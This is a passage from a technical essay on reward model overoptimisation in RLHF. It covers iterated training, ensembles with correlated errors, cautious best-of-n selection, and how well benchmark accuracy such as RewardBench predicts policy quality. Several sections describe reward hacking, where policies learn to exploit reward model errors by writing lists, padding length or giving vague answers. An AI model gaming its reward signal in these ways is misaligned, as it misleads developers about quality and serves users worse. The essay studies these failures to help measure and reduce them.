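Using k rounds therefore gains βd log k over a single round, which is 0.69βd for two rounds and 1.39βd for four. The formula can't hold for very large k, because it implies that the gain grows without limit as the rounds get shorter, and the curve is unreliable at such short distances.

This calculation assumes that iteration leaves the α part unchanged, so it can't show whether iteration reduces the regressional effect. If the new reward model learns from the old comparisons as well as the new ones, it should have less noise, and α should rise.

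Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested four rounds of iterated RLHF in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They used a small policy (410 million parameters), even smaller proxy reward models and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model, which labelled answers to 1,000 instructions per round. Overoptimisation shrank from round to round but persisted after the fourth in every variant they used. For most variants, the gains tailed off after three rounds in a roughly logarithmic pattern.

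Training each new reward model on all the comparisons collected so far worked far better than using only the latest ones. Some of this advantage probably comes from having more data, which supports the idea that iteration also reduces noise. Restarting each round from the original policy was safe but limited how far optimisation could go, while policies that carried on from an overoptimised round often failed to recover.

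New human labels are expensive, and some researchers have tried to do without them. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) updates the reward model continually during training and gives it the policy's internal activations as an extra input. On a standard test of chatbot answers, this raised the win rate by 5 to 8 percentage points over ordinary training. But for each prompt, the update treats the answer that the reward model currently scores highest as better than the one it scores lowest. If an answer scored highest because of an error, the update would reinforce that error. The method may help the reward model keep up with a changing policy, but it can't replace people who notice when the highest-scoring answer is bad.

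### Averaging several reward models

Averaging is the standard way to reduce measurement noise, so developers might train several reward models, called an ensemble, and average their scores. This helps less when the models make the same mistakes.

Suppose m reward models each have noise variance τ², and the correlation between any two models' errors is ρ. Each error can then be split into a shared part with variance ρτ² and a private part with variance (1 − ρ)τ². Averaging leaves the shared part alone and divides the variance of the private part by m, so the average has noise variance

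τ² · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/m).

The table applies this to the earlier best-of-100 example, in which true value and noise both have variance 1 and the response that a single reward model scores highest has an expected true value of 1.77.

| Correlation of errors (ρ) | Noise variance, five models | Winner's true value, five models | Winner's true value, unlimited models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 2.29 | 2.51 |
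| 0.5 | 0.60 | 1.98 | 2.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 1.81 | 1.82 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.77 | 1.77 |

Five reward models with independent errors recover most of the true reward that a single model loses. If their errors have a correlation of 0.9, even an unlimited number of models would recover almost none of it.

Averaging is the best way to combine scores when their errors are independent and normal with equal variances, because the average then keeps all the information the individual scores contain about quality. It can work badly when errors are rare and huge. Suppose five reward models each give enormous bonuses to a random 1% of answers and are otherwise exactly right. About 4.9% of answers get a bonus from at least one model, and the bonus is still enormous after it is divided by five. The winner of best-of-100 under the average is then worth only about 0.02, compared with 0.92 under a single model,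 even though averaging cuts the noise variance by a factor of five. Taking the lowest of the five scores avoids the problem almost completely, because an answer would need a bonus from all five models to get an enormous score.

Coste and colleagues compared three ways of combining the scores of five reward models: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement. The models had the same training data and differed only in their random seeds, which set the starting weights of the scoring layer and the order of the training examples. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 draws, all three methods ended with a gold reward about 30% higher than a single model's when the labels were clean, and up to about 75% higher when a quarter of the labels were wrong.

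With wrong labels, the gold reward still rose and then fell under the average, but it didn't fall under the two more cautious methods. One would expect this if label noise sometimes leads a single reward model to badly overrate an answer, although the experiment doesn't establish how the errors are distributed. Under PPO, the cautious methods reduced overoptimisation but eliminated it only with a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

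Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, were less optimistic. They used real preference data to study where shared errors come from. They trained five language models from scratch, differing only in their random seed, then turned each into five reward models, again with different seeds. They did this at three sizes and for three tasks.

The 25 reward models in each group had almost the same accuracy. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest models averaged 71.4% on held-out pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Despite their similar accuracy, two reward models built on different language models chose different best answers from the same 16 more than half the time, and each tended to score the other's choice much lower than its own. Reward models built on the same language model agreed more and tended to overrate the same answers.

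Ensembles built on different language models therefore worked better than those built on the same one. Summaries optimised with the largest single reward models beat the starting policy's summaries 85.3% of the time on average. This rose to 87.3% with an ensemble of five built on the same language model, and to 90% with five built on different ones. Under reinforcement learning, the gold measure, which was the score from a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, sometimes fell even with ensembles, though least often with those built on different language models. There was more deterioration when a separate language model that wasn't trained on that data judged the results, probably because the larger reward model shared some of the ensemble's mistakes.

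Every member of an ensemble gave high scores to some of the same failures, so the ensemble did too. A policy trained to be helpful began to write its answers as lists. Lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data, but about half of the policy's answers after training. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length. When the aim was factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong.

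The two studies disagree about how much ensembles help, and Eisenstein and colleagues have the more realistic test for shared errors. The wrong labels in Coste's experiment were random, so they couldn't give all five reward models the same bias, as consistently biased annotators can. Even clean data leaves some cases uncovered, and similar models tend to generalise to those cases in the same way. An ensemble is still worth having, but agreement among its members is weak evidence that an answer is good when the answer is unlike anything in their training data.

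Taking the lowest score also has a practical problem. Because scores have no fixed zero, one model's scores for a prompt may all be ten points lower than the others'. The lowest score is then always that model's, so the ensemble in effect has one member. Averaging avoids this, because the offset doesn't change which answer has the highest average. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented the problem by adding a term to the training objective that keeps the scores in each pair centred near zero.

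Running five large reward models takes a lot of compute, so researchers have looked for ensembles that need less. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* uses one network with three separate scoring layers and reports about the same gold reward as with three complete models. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles resisted overoptimisation better when they varied small add-on sets of weights inside the network as well as the scoring layer, rather than the scoring layer alone. The arithmetic above gives a reason to expect this, since scoring layers that share the rest of a network can't differ much in their mistakes.

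### Selecting more cautiously

A developer can also keep a single reward model and change how the final answer is chosen. *From Curiosity to Caution* subtracts an uncertainty estimate from each score before picking the highest. The estimate comes from a second network trained to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers, so answers that look unusual are marked down. This is somewhat like shrinking noisy scores more than precise ones. In the reported experiments, performance kept improving as n increased, while ordinary best-of-n improved and then declined.

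Another option is to rely less on the single highest score. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which optimising an imperfect proxy harder must eventually make answers worse, and proposes HedgeTune, a procedure for choosing how hard to select. In its experiments, hedged methods did significantly better than ordinary best-of-n.

The benefit was smaller for robots. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studied systems that turn camera images and instructions into movements, and found that selection increasingly favoured candidates with overestimated scores as the number of candidates grew. With 75 candidates, the study tried drawing one at random, weighted towards higher scores, instead of always taking the top one. No single setting was best for both completing tasks safely and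 avoiding violations of the safety constraints under every type of scoring error.

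## An experimental test of accuracy as a predictor

In their ICLR 2025 paper, Wen and colleagues related accuracy to the shrinkage factor and also tested whether more accurate reward models lead to better policies. They trained ten reward models of varying quality, optimised a policy against each, and checked how well accuracy predicted the results.

### RewardBench

The test pairs came from *RewardBench*, a public benchmark that Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) describe as the first toolkit for benchmarking reward models. Each item has a prompt, a better answer and a worse answer, and people have verified which is which. Reward models are scored by their pairwise accuracy on these items. Lambert and colleagues looked for pairs with a clear reason to prefer one answer, such as a bug or a factual error in the other.

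The benchmark has 2,985 items in four sections.

| Section | Items | Typical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | A strong chatbot's answer against a weak one's |
| Chat Hard | 456 | A correct answer against a polished one that misses the instruction |
| Safety | 740 | A refusal against a harmful answer, or a helpful answer against a needless refusal |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | Working code or a correct solution against a faulty one |

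The original leaderboard also counted four older preference datasets, at half the weight of the other sections. At publication, the best open model on it scored 96.9% on Chat but only 76.8% on Chat Hard. *BiasScope* (2026) still uses the benchmark to look for biases in language models that judge answers.

In one subset of Chat, the better answers had ratings of 10 and the worse ones had ratings of 1. Pairs like these are much easier than the random pairs that the formula for the shrinkage factor assumes.

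### Ten reward models that take turns as gold

Wen and colleagues built all ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. They combined eight public preference datasets into 112,400 comparisons and set aside 7,052 for validation. To make the reward models differ, they flipped the labels on a different share of randomly chosen training pairs for each model, so that the worse answer counted as the preferred one.

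One of the ten reward models then served as the gold model and the other nine as proxies. Repeating this with every model as gold gives 10 × 9 = 90 proxy-gold pairs. The design needs only one optimised policy per reward model, because any of the other nine can grade that policy.

Accuracy in this experiment is how often a reward model agrees with the gold model about which of two answers is better. It does not use the human labels in RewardBench. For any pair of models, accuracy is the same whichever one is treated as gold.

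The starting policy was again Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For best-of-n sampling, the researchers used each reward model to select from 1,280 answers to each of the 2,733 distinct prompts in RewardBench, which took about 35 million scores in total. Selecting from 1,280 answers corresponds to a KL divergence of at most 6.2. The researchers also trained a policy against each reward model using PPO without a KL penalty.

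### The normalised drop ratio

Policy regret is the gold reward that a developer loses by optimising the proxy instead of the gold reward itself. Measuring it exactly would require the best possible policy, which nobody can compute. Wen and colleagues compare two policies that they optimised with the same settings, one against the proxy and the other against the gold model. Let G be a policy's average gold reward. Their measure, the normalised drop ratio, is

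NDR = (G(proxy-optimised) − G(starting)) / (G(gold-optimised) − G(starting)).

Suppose the starting policy has an average gold reward of 0, optimising against the gold model raises it to 2.0, and optimising against the proxy raises it to 1.5. The ratio is 0.75, so the developer gets three quarters of the possible gain.

The ratio's name is confusing, and so is the paper's habit of calling it regret, because a higher value is better. A ratio of 1 means that optimising the proxy achieved all of the possible gain, 0 means that it achieved none, and a negative ratio means that the policy got worse. The regret, as a share of the possible gain, is 1 minus the ratio. A positive correlation between accuracy and regret in the paper therefore means that more accurate reward models tended to produce better policies.

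For best-of-n sampling with independent normal noise, the ratio, meaning the share of a perfect selector's gain that the developer keeps, is √k. The experiment can therefore show how well the normal model describes real reward models.

### How well accuracy predicted the outcome

The main results are below. Spearman's correlation here compares the ranking of reward models by accuracy with their ranking by normalised drop ratio. It is 1 when the rankings match exactly and 0 when they are unrelated.

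| Measure of agreement | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman's correlation | 0.753 | 0.610 |
| Pearson's (ordinary) correlation | 0.752 | 0.640 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.656 | 0.465 |
| Mean reciprocal rank | 0.633 | 0.517 |

Kendall's tau is probably the easiest measure to interpret. A tau of 0.656 means the more accurate of two reward models led to the better result about 83% of the time. Under PPO the figure is about 73%.

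The mean reciprocal rank measures how well accuracy identifies the best reward model. For each gold model, the researchers take the most accurate proxy and find where its policy ranks among all the proxies' policies. They score a first place as 1, a second place as 1/2, a third as 1/3 and so on, then average the scores. Choosing at random among nine proxies would give an average of 0.31. Choosing by accuracy does much better, but the most accurate proxy often didn't produce the best policy.

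The paper's abstract calls the correlation weak, which seems harsh for best-of-n. The bigger problem for a developer is that reward models with similar accuracy had quite different normalised drop ratios. The correlations also cover comparisons between good reward models and bad ones, so accuracy would be much less helpful than they suggest for choosing between two candidates whose accuracy differs by a point or two.

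Accuracy can't fully explain the normalised drop ratios. Swapping the gold model and the proxy leaves accuracy unchanged, but Wen and colleagues found no obvious symmetry in the ratios under either method. If the two models' scores were jointly normal with correlation ρ, best-of-n selection by either model would achieve a share ρ of the ideal gain in the other's score, so the ratio should be about the same in both directions. The asymmetry is therefore also evidence against the normal model.

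Wen and colleagues expected accuracy to predict performance under best-of-n better than performance under PPO, because best-of-n stays closer to the starting policy and is more stable. The results of *RewardBench 2* are consistent with this expectation.

### Which answers to compare

One way to improve the test is to use answers from the policy the developer plans to optimise. Wen and colleagues tried this by sampling answers from four language models, including the Llama model used as the starting policy, and measuring accuracy on each model's answers separately.

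For best-of-n, Llama's own answers gave the lowest correlation of the four, 0.644, and answers from Vicuna-7B, an older chat model, gave the highest, 0.703. The original RewardBench pairs gave a higher correlation than all four, 0.753. Under PPO, Llama's answers gave the highest correlation, 0.648, against 0.610 for the original pairs, but this difference is smaller than the reported error of ±0.047.

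This is surprising, since optimisation starts from Llama's answers. One possible reason is that two answers from the same model are often almost equally good. Ranking such a pair wrongly matters little, so these pairs add noise to the accuracy figure but little information about serious errors. The original pairs have larger and clearer differences.

The quality of the compared answers seems to matter more than their source. Wen and colleagues sorted several answers to each prompt by gold reward, divided them into bins, and built test sets by taking the preferred answer from one bin and the rejected answer from another. For best-of-n, accuracy predicted the outcome best when the preferred answer was of average rank and the rejected one was worse. For PPO, it did so when the preferred answer ranked high and the rejected one was average. They recommend pairing an answer of average rank with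 one that is clearly better or worse.

The best-of-n result is surprising because best-of-1,280 chooses among the top scorers, so one would expect comparisons between good answers to matter most. A possible explanation, which the experiment doesn't test, is that a reward model does the most damage when it scores a mediocre or bad answer as excellent, and comparisons among such answers may reveal that tendency. The best bins were also picked from many noisy correlations, all computed on the same ten reward models, so their correlations would probably be lower in a new experiment.

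### Which prompts to use

In the experiments so far, the accuracy test and the optimised policy used the same prompts. Developers can rarely do this, because users will ask questions that the benchmark doesn't contain. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that benchmark accuracy may mislead when its prompts differ substantially from those in training.

Wen and colleagues split the prompts into five categories and compared accuracy in each with the outcome in each. For each outcome category, the table gives the Spearman correlation with accuracy in the same category, then the category whose accuracy predicted that outcome best.

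| Outcome measured on | Best-of-n, same category | Best-of-n, best predictor | PPO, same category | PPO, best predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.53 | Chat Hard (0.68) | 0.35 | Safety (0.61) |
| Chat Hard | 0.68 | Chat Hard (0.68) | 0.48 | Safety (0.58) |
| Code | 0.72 | Code (0.72) | 0.53 | Code (0.53) |
| Maths | 0.61 | Maths (0.61) | 0.15 | Safety (0.31) |
| Safety | 0.69 | Chat Hard (0.71) | 0.53 | Safety (0.53) |

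For best-of-n, accuracy usually predicts the outcome better when the test pairs come from the same category as the prompts. This is clearest for maths, where accuracy on maths pairs has a correlation of 0.61 with the outcome on maths prompts, and no other category gets above 0.34. Ordinary chat is an exception, since accuracy on Chat Hard pairs predicts its outcome better than accuracy on Chat pairs does. The Chat pairs may be too easy, as nearly all of the top twenty open models on the original leaderboard scored above 90% on them.

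The pattern does not hold under PPO, where accuracy on maths pairs barely predicts the outcome on maths prompts. Best-of-n handles each prompt separately, but PPO adjusts one set of parameters using all the prompts. Wen and colleagues suggest that categories may therefore influence each other. For example, an error on safety prompts could change the policy's behaviour in a way that carries over to its maths answers.

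They also had GPT-4o rephrase a growing share of the test prompts or replace them with new prompts in the same category. Rephrasing had little effect on the correlation for best-of-n. Under PPO, the correlation fell steadily as the share of changed prompts grew.

### More answers per prompt

A test set can also include more than two answers per prompt. Five answers form ten pairs and also let the developer compare whole rankings. Wen and colleagues resampled the answers 64 times and calculated the Spearman correlation between each metric and the normalised drop ratio.

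| Metric | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, two answers | 0.635 ± 0.039 | 0.642 ± 0.047 |
| Accuracy, five answers | 0.656 ± 0.015 | 0.671 ± 0.018 |
| Kendall's tau, five answers | 0.665 ± 0.016 | 0.686 ± 0.019 |
| ξ correlation, five answers | 0.677 ± 0.026 | 0.688 ± 0.026 |
| Best-of-5 | 0.666 ± 0.020 | 0.670 ± 0.024 |
| Expected calibration error, five answers | 0.173 ± 0.016 | 0.063 ± 0.014 |

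Using five answers instead of two raises the correlation for accuracy by 0.02 to 0.03, which is within the error bars of the two-answer test. The clearer benefit is that the error bars shrink by more than half, meaning the result depends much less on which answers are in the test set.

The differences among the five-answer metrics are too small to choose between them. Ties were rare, so accuracy and Kendall's tau should have nearly identical correlations with the outcome. These correlations differ by 0.009 for best-of-n and 0.015 for PPO, and most of the other differences are about as small.

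The ξ correlation did best by a narrow margin. To calculate it, sort the N answers by gold reward, write down their proxy ranks in that order, and add up the absolute differences between neighbouring ranks. With S as this sum,

ξ = 1 − 3S / (N² − 1).

If the proxy ranks five answers in the right order, each neighbouring difference is 1, so S is 4 and ξ is 0.5, the highest possible value for five answers. A proxy that ranks them in exactly the reverse order also gets 0.5, because ξ measures whether two rankings are related but not in which direction. This probably mattered little here, since every proxy was trained on versions of the same data, but it makes ξ risky to use alone.

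Best-of-5 is the normalised drop ratio for a choice among five answers. As a predictor of best-of-1,280, it was only 0.01 ahead of accuracy, although it tests selection directly. A choice among five answers rarely involves the extreme scores that decide a choice among 1,280.

Expected calibration error was nearly useless as a predictor. It groups pairs of answers by the gap between their scores and compares the accuracy in each group with the accuracy the Bradley–Terry formula predicts for that gap. Doubling every score would change a reward model's calibration, but best-of-n would still select the same answers.

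More answers per prompt also require more labelling. Wen and colleagues found that, for a fixed total number of answers, using more answers per prompt generally helped more than using more prompts, though the advantage shrank as the test set grew. This finding also held when they optimised a different model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. Larger test sets eventually stopped improving the correlation, so the remaining scatter isn't due only to testing on too few answers.

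Wen and colleagues then fixed the number of comparisons that annotators make, which is closer to what a developer pays for. Simulated annotators ranked the answers through pairwise choices and made mistakes according to the Bradley–Terry formula, most often on close pairs. Extra answers per prompt still helped for best-of-n, but the benefit faded quickly when the budget was small. They gave no significant advantage under PPO. In their slides, Wen and colleagues state that extra answers are more effective on a fixed budget, without mentioning these limits.

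The original RewardBench pairs, with only two answers per prompt, had a correlation of 0.753 for best-of-n, higher than any five-answer metric in the table. For best-of-n at least, choosing the pairs carefully may help more than collecting extra answers.

### Departures from the normal-noise curve

The normal model predicts a single curve linking accuracy to the shrinkage factor. To compare this curve with their best-of-n results, Wen and colleagues normalised the scores and divided each optimised policy's gold reward by its proxy score. Several reward models were far from the curve, and models with similar accuracy had quite different ratios.

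The published derivation of the curve has a gap. It defines the ratio for an optimised policy, but then averages gold reward and proxy score over the starting policy's answers. Both averages are zero by assumption, so the ratio is 0/0, and the final step cancels a factor of zero. Averaging over the selected answers fixes this. Answers with a proxy score of c have an average gold reward of kc, however the developer selects among scores, so the ratio is k whenever the selected answers' average proxy score isn't zero.

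The predicted curve and the measurements may also be mismatched. If normalising means dividing the gold and proxy scores by their own standard deviations, the measured ratio under normal noise should be √k instead of k. This would move the whole predicted curve, but it can't explain why reward models with the same accuracy differ.

Part of the scatter could come from the test pairs, because the gaps in quality between RewardBench answers depend on which model is gold. If one gold model scores the answers far apart and another scores them close together, the same accuracy can correspond to different amounts of noise. We therefore can't conclude from the scatter alone that something besides regressional error is involved.

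A fall in gold reward is stronger evidence, since independent normal noise can't cause one. Wen and colleagues plot the gold reward during best-of-n sampling for two gold models, one trained on the unflipped labels and one trained with 15% of its labels flipped. As selection became stricter, the gold reward clearly fell with one gold model but barely fell with the other.

A proxy selects the same answers whichever model is gold. The two gold models must therefore give those answers different scores, with one giving lower scores to the answers the proxy scores highest. Overoptimisation depends on how a proxy's errors relate to the particular goal, so a reward model that is safe to optimise for one goal may not be safe for another, even if its accuracy is the same for both. Wen and colleagues suggest that other kinds of Goodhart effect may be involved, but the experiment doesn't identify which,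 and it doesn't rule out heavy-tailed noise.

### Do the results hold in other settings?

In the appendix, Wen and colleagues repeat the best-of-n test with reward models that differ in other ways. In one experiment, they built the reward models from Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. In another, they divided the training data into ten parts and trained the first reward model on one part, the second on two, and so on. Accuracy predicted the outcome much less well when the models differed in amount of training data than when they differed in size. The researchers think this may be because the models in the data experiment were so similar in accuracy. If so, the result supports the worry that accuracy is least useful for choosing between similarly accurate models.

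They also tested existing open reward models. For each of the 80 chat questions in MT-Bench, each reward model scored 32 answers from a Llama-3 model, and GPT-4o graded the highest-scoring answer. Reward models with higher RewardBench scores tended to get higher grades, but grades again varied among those with similar scores. This test is more realistic, although GPT-4o's grades are also a proxy, and 32 answers is far fewer than 1,280.

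Another check varied the KL penalty in PPO. The Spearman correlation rose from 0.484 with no penalty to 0.669 at a penalty of 0.05, then fell to 0.627 at 0.10. The mean reciprocal rank fell from 0.516 to 0.375 as the penalty rose from 0 to 0.10. Accuracy therefore became a better predictor of the reward models' overall order but a worse predictor of which one was best. Wen and colleagues suggest that a small penalty makes PPO more predictable but also holds back the policies trained with the best reward models. A penalty of 0.5 could make training collapse.

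The zero-penalty result is a bit worrying. Its Spearman correlation was 0.484, but the main experiment's was 0.610, also with no penalty and, according to the appendix, with the same reward models. The appendix doesn't explain this difference of 0.126, which is nearly as large as the main experiment's gap of 0.143 between best-of-n and PPO, so the PPO figures should have wide error bars.

### How far the experiment can be trusted

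Randomly flipped labels are a fairly mild error. Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B 90% of the time, and someone flips 20% of the labels at random. A then wins 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the comparisons, so it is still the favourite. As long as fewer than half the labels are flipped, a reward model with unlimited data would learn smaller gaps between the answers' scores but rank the answers in nearly the same order. Flipping mainly makes that order harder to learn from limited data.

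Real annotators also share biases, such as a preference for longer or more confident answers, which more data doesn't remove. Wen and colleagues filtered out very long samples and balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected answers, which would have weakened the well-known bias toward length. Their experiment therefore provides little evidence about cases where two reward models have the same accuracy but one is noisy and the other is biased. Accuracy might well predict the outcome even worse in those cases.

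The gold models are also very similar to the proxies. All ten reward models started from the same language model and were trained on the same comparisons, apart from the flips. If they all overrate the same kind of answer, the experiment misses the error because the gold model makes it too. Gao and colleagues' comparison of validation loss with gold reward has a similar limitation.

Ten reward models is a small sample, even though they form 90 combinations. Each optimised policy appears in nine of those combinations, and because accuracy is symmetric there are at most 45 different accuracy values. For a single gold model with nine proxies, a Spearman correlation of 0.75 has a rough 95% confidence interval from 0.2 to 0.95. Averaging over ten gold models narrows this interval, but by less than if the gold models were independent. The paper's error bars don't include this uncertainty, because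 they come from resampling the test answers with the same ten reward models.

Other work supports the general finding more than the exact numbers. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, also report a weak correlation between existing benchmarks and the performance of optimised policies. The most useful comparison is an experiment that measured the outcome by human judgement. LMArena's researchers, as described in *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, trained a Llama model with each of nine popular reward models, then collected 12,190 human votes on the resulting chatbots. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that the resulting benchmark had a Pearson correlation of 0.77 with those human preferences, and that accuracy was among the best predictors. This is close to the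 0.75 that Wen and colleagues found for best-of-n. But nine reward models is also a small sample, and the researchers used it to choose the best predictor from many metrics, so the 0.77 may be somewhat too high.

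## Alternatives to accuracy, and the cost of picking the top scorer

The most reliable way to judge a reward model is to optimise a policy against it and have people judge the result. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* describes this as the gold standard, but too expensive for routine use. The alternatives try to predict the result from cheaper measurements. So far, they predict the results of best-of-n sampling much better than those of reinforcement learning.

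### One right answer among four

*RewardBench 2* keeps accuracy as its measure but makes the test harder. Most items have one right answer and three wrong ones, and a reward model passes only if it gives the right answer the highest score. Random guessing therefore scores 25%. About 70% of the 1,865 prompts are real questions that people had asked chatbots and that earlier benchmarks hadn't used.

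| Domain | Items | What the reward model has to recognise |
|---|---|---|
| Focus | 495 | An answer to the question the user actually asked |
| Factuality | 475 | An answer without factual errors |
| Safety | 450 | When to comply and when to refuse |
| Maths | 183 | A correct solution |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | An answer that obeys a rule such as avoiding the letter u |
| Ties | 102 | Any of several right answers, over every wrong one |

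The Ties domain uses prompts with several equally good answers. One asks for a colour of the rainbow, so it has seven right answers. A reward model does well if it scores every right answer above every wrong one, and if the gap between the two groups is larger than the spread among the right answers. Differences in score between equally good answers are noise, so Ties comes closer than any other part of the benchmark to measuring noise directly.

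Leading reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. Much of that drop could come from the format alone, because a model must now rank the right answer above three wrong ones instead of one. A model that ranks the right answer above each wrong one 90% of the time would rank it above all three only 73% of the time if the comparisons were independent. They aren't independent, because they share the same right answer, so the real effect is probably smaller.

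To check whether the scores predict anything, the benchmark's developers had 113 reward models each choose among 16 answers to each question from seven other tests, on subjects including maths, coding and general knowledge. The average benchmark score had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the average quality of the chosen answers. This result isn't directly comparable with the correlation Wen and colleagues found for ordinary accuracy, which they call weak. The 113 reward models ranged from very good to very bad, which makes a high correlation easier to get. The answers also came from a fairly weak language model, which the developers used because stronger models got too many answers right for the reward model's choice to matter.

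### The same benchmark under reinforcement learning

The developers also trained a policy with PPO against 17 of the reward models. The policy started from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model, which averaged 54.1 on nine tests before PPO.

| Reward models | Benchmark score | Policy's score after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine decent ones, matched to the policy | 50–69 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Three poor ones, matched to the policy | 6–42 | 38.0–56.4 |
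| Five good ones, poorly matched | 66–73 | 54.5–58.5 |

The benchmark can identify a terrible reward model, but it doesn't help choose among the nine decent ones, because they produced almost equally good policies. The developers give no correlation for PPO, but their published results imply a correlation of about 0.72 across all 17 reward models. Without the worst model, it falls to 0.21. Among the 14 reward models that scored about 50 or higher, it is −0.72.

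The top scorer, with a benchmark score of 72.9, was also the best of the 17 reward models at choosing among 16 answers. But PPO against it raised the policy's score only from 54.1 to 54.5, while PPO against a reward model with a benchmark score of 49.8 raised it to 60.2. Results like this are sometimes called the accuracy paradox, after a 2024 paper by Chen and colleagues, *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*.

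The negative correlation comes from the five poorly matched models. Two were trained only on preference data whose prompts differed from those used in PPO. The other three, which did worst, started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct instead of a Tulu model. With the same preference data and similar training settings, reward models built on Tulu led to policies scoring around 60, while one built on Llama led to a policy scoring 56.4.

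The developers conclude that a reward model should come from the same lineage as the policy. They define lineage narrowly enough that the Tulu models and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct count as different lineages, even though both are further-trained versions of the same base model. The experiment doesn't establish why lineage matters. Part of the reason may be that reward models rank text from the model they were built on slightly higher than other reward models do, so a Llama-based reward model might reward a Tulu policy for sounding like Llama. The experiment also used only one starting policy, which makes it hard to know how general the finding is. The developers advise applying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to one's own model instead of downloading the top scorer.

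A later paper, *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), reported results even less favourable to the benchmark. It trained four small policies against each of 13 reward models using RLOO, a reinforcement learning method, and used another reward model to measure gold reward. The reward models' accuracy on prompts from *RewardBench 2* correlated negatively with the gold reward gained in training. Accuracy on pairs from the training prompts predicted the gain better, but the correlation was still below 0.4, and sometimes negative.

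This looks like a contradiction of the 0.87, but the two experiments measured different things:

- The 0.87 is for choosing among 16 answers from a fixed language model. Shang and colleagues changed the policy itself, as PPO does.
- The seven tests behind the 0.87 mostly have answers that can be checked. In the later experiment, "better" meant a higher score from the gold model on general chat prompts.
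- The 13 reward models came from several families, so many were probably poorly matched to the policies they trained.

Poor labels can't explain the negative correlation, because Shang and colleagues relabelled the benchmark's answers with the gold model before measuring accuracy. They also left out the Ties domain. With only 13 reward models, a correlation of 0.4 has a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.2 to 0.8, so each correlation is weak evidence on its own. But the PPO results from the benchmark's own developers point the same way, and *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* remarks that, among top reward models, scores on the original RewardBench now correlate negatively with results after training. The high correlation is good evidence for using the benchmark with best-of-n, but hardly any for using it with reinforcement learning.

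Shang and colleagues also tried a version of accuracy that ignores some mistakes. If a reward model ranks a pair wrongly but scores the worse answer below the policy's current average, training generally won't make that answer more common, so their harm-aware accuracy doesn't count the mistake. Computing it requires only a few sampled answers per prompt. It usually predicted the outcome better than plain accuracy, but its correlation with the outcome stayed below 0.4.

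### Testing selection directly

A developer can measure the quality of the answer a reward model scores highest, instead of how often the model orders two answers correctly. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* does this in one half of its benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations. The other half measures agreement with 16,038 human votes on answers from 20 language models.

For the selection test, the researchers took 2,555 prompts with checkable answers, such as maths problems and programming tasks, and collected 32 answers to each from a single language model. A program marked every answer right or wrong, so the test needed no human judgement. The reward model then scored K of the answers to each prompt, and the researchers plotted how often the highest-scoring answer was right as K rose from 1 to 32.

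The curve can reveal overoptimisation, which accuracy can't. Suppose a reward model's top-scoring answer is right 60% of the time at K = 8 but only 55% of the time at K = 32. The extra answers have given the reward model more chances to overrate one. The researchers therefore record both the highest point of the curve and its end. A gap between the two is a direct sign of overoptimisation, and many reward models showed one on the programming tasks.

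The answers also make a difficult accuracy test. When the researchers paired right and wrong answers from the same language model, the reward models and chatbots they tested averaged between 56% and 69% accuracy. Two of them did worse than chance on programming.

The test's main weakness is that it uses only 32 answers. Choosing from 32 gives a KL divergence of at most 2.5, compared with 6.2 for the 1,280 answers in Wen and colleagues' experiment. If a reward model hugely overrates one answer in a thousand, a set of 32 contains such an answer only about 3% of the time, so the curve would barely change. The test also can't show how the reward model will score answers that appear only after reinforcement learning, because the language model that writes the answers stays fixed.

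### Overoptimisation as the yardstick

Kim and colleagues use the degree of overoptimisation to judge benchmarks. They argue that overoptimisation reflects both how well a reward model agrees with human preferences and what kind of learning signal it gives the policy. A good benchmark should therefore give low scores to the reward models that lead to the most overoptimisation. Identifying these models requires optimised policies and some measure of true quality, so the approach is mainly useful for designing a test once that takes little compute to reuse.

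They draw three lessons for test design. First, the preferred and rejected answers should differ as little as possible except in correctness. If the right answers also tend to be longer or better formatted, a reward model can pass by rewarding length or formatting, and a policy will learn to exploit that. A pair can differ greatly in correctness and hardly at all in style, so this lesson is compatible with Wen and colleagues' advice to use pairs with a clear difference in quality.

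The second lesson is to make several comparisons per prompt, across a wide range of good and bad answers. This fits Wen and colleagues' finding that more answers per prompt often help. The third is to take answers from many language models, since a reward model has to score many kinds of text during optimisation. Reward models also tend to give higher scores to text from their own base model, so a test built from one model's answers could favour reward models related to that model.

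Kim and colleagues also recommend treating the degree of overoptimisation as a useful tool rather than the goal, because test designs that correlated extremely highly with it correlated less with some measures of downstream performance. This is sensible, since overoptimisation is itself a proxy. A reward model that gives nearly every answer the same score might cause little overoptimisation simply because the policy learns little from it.

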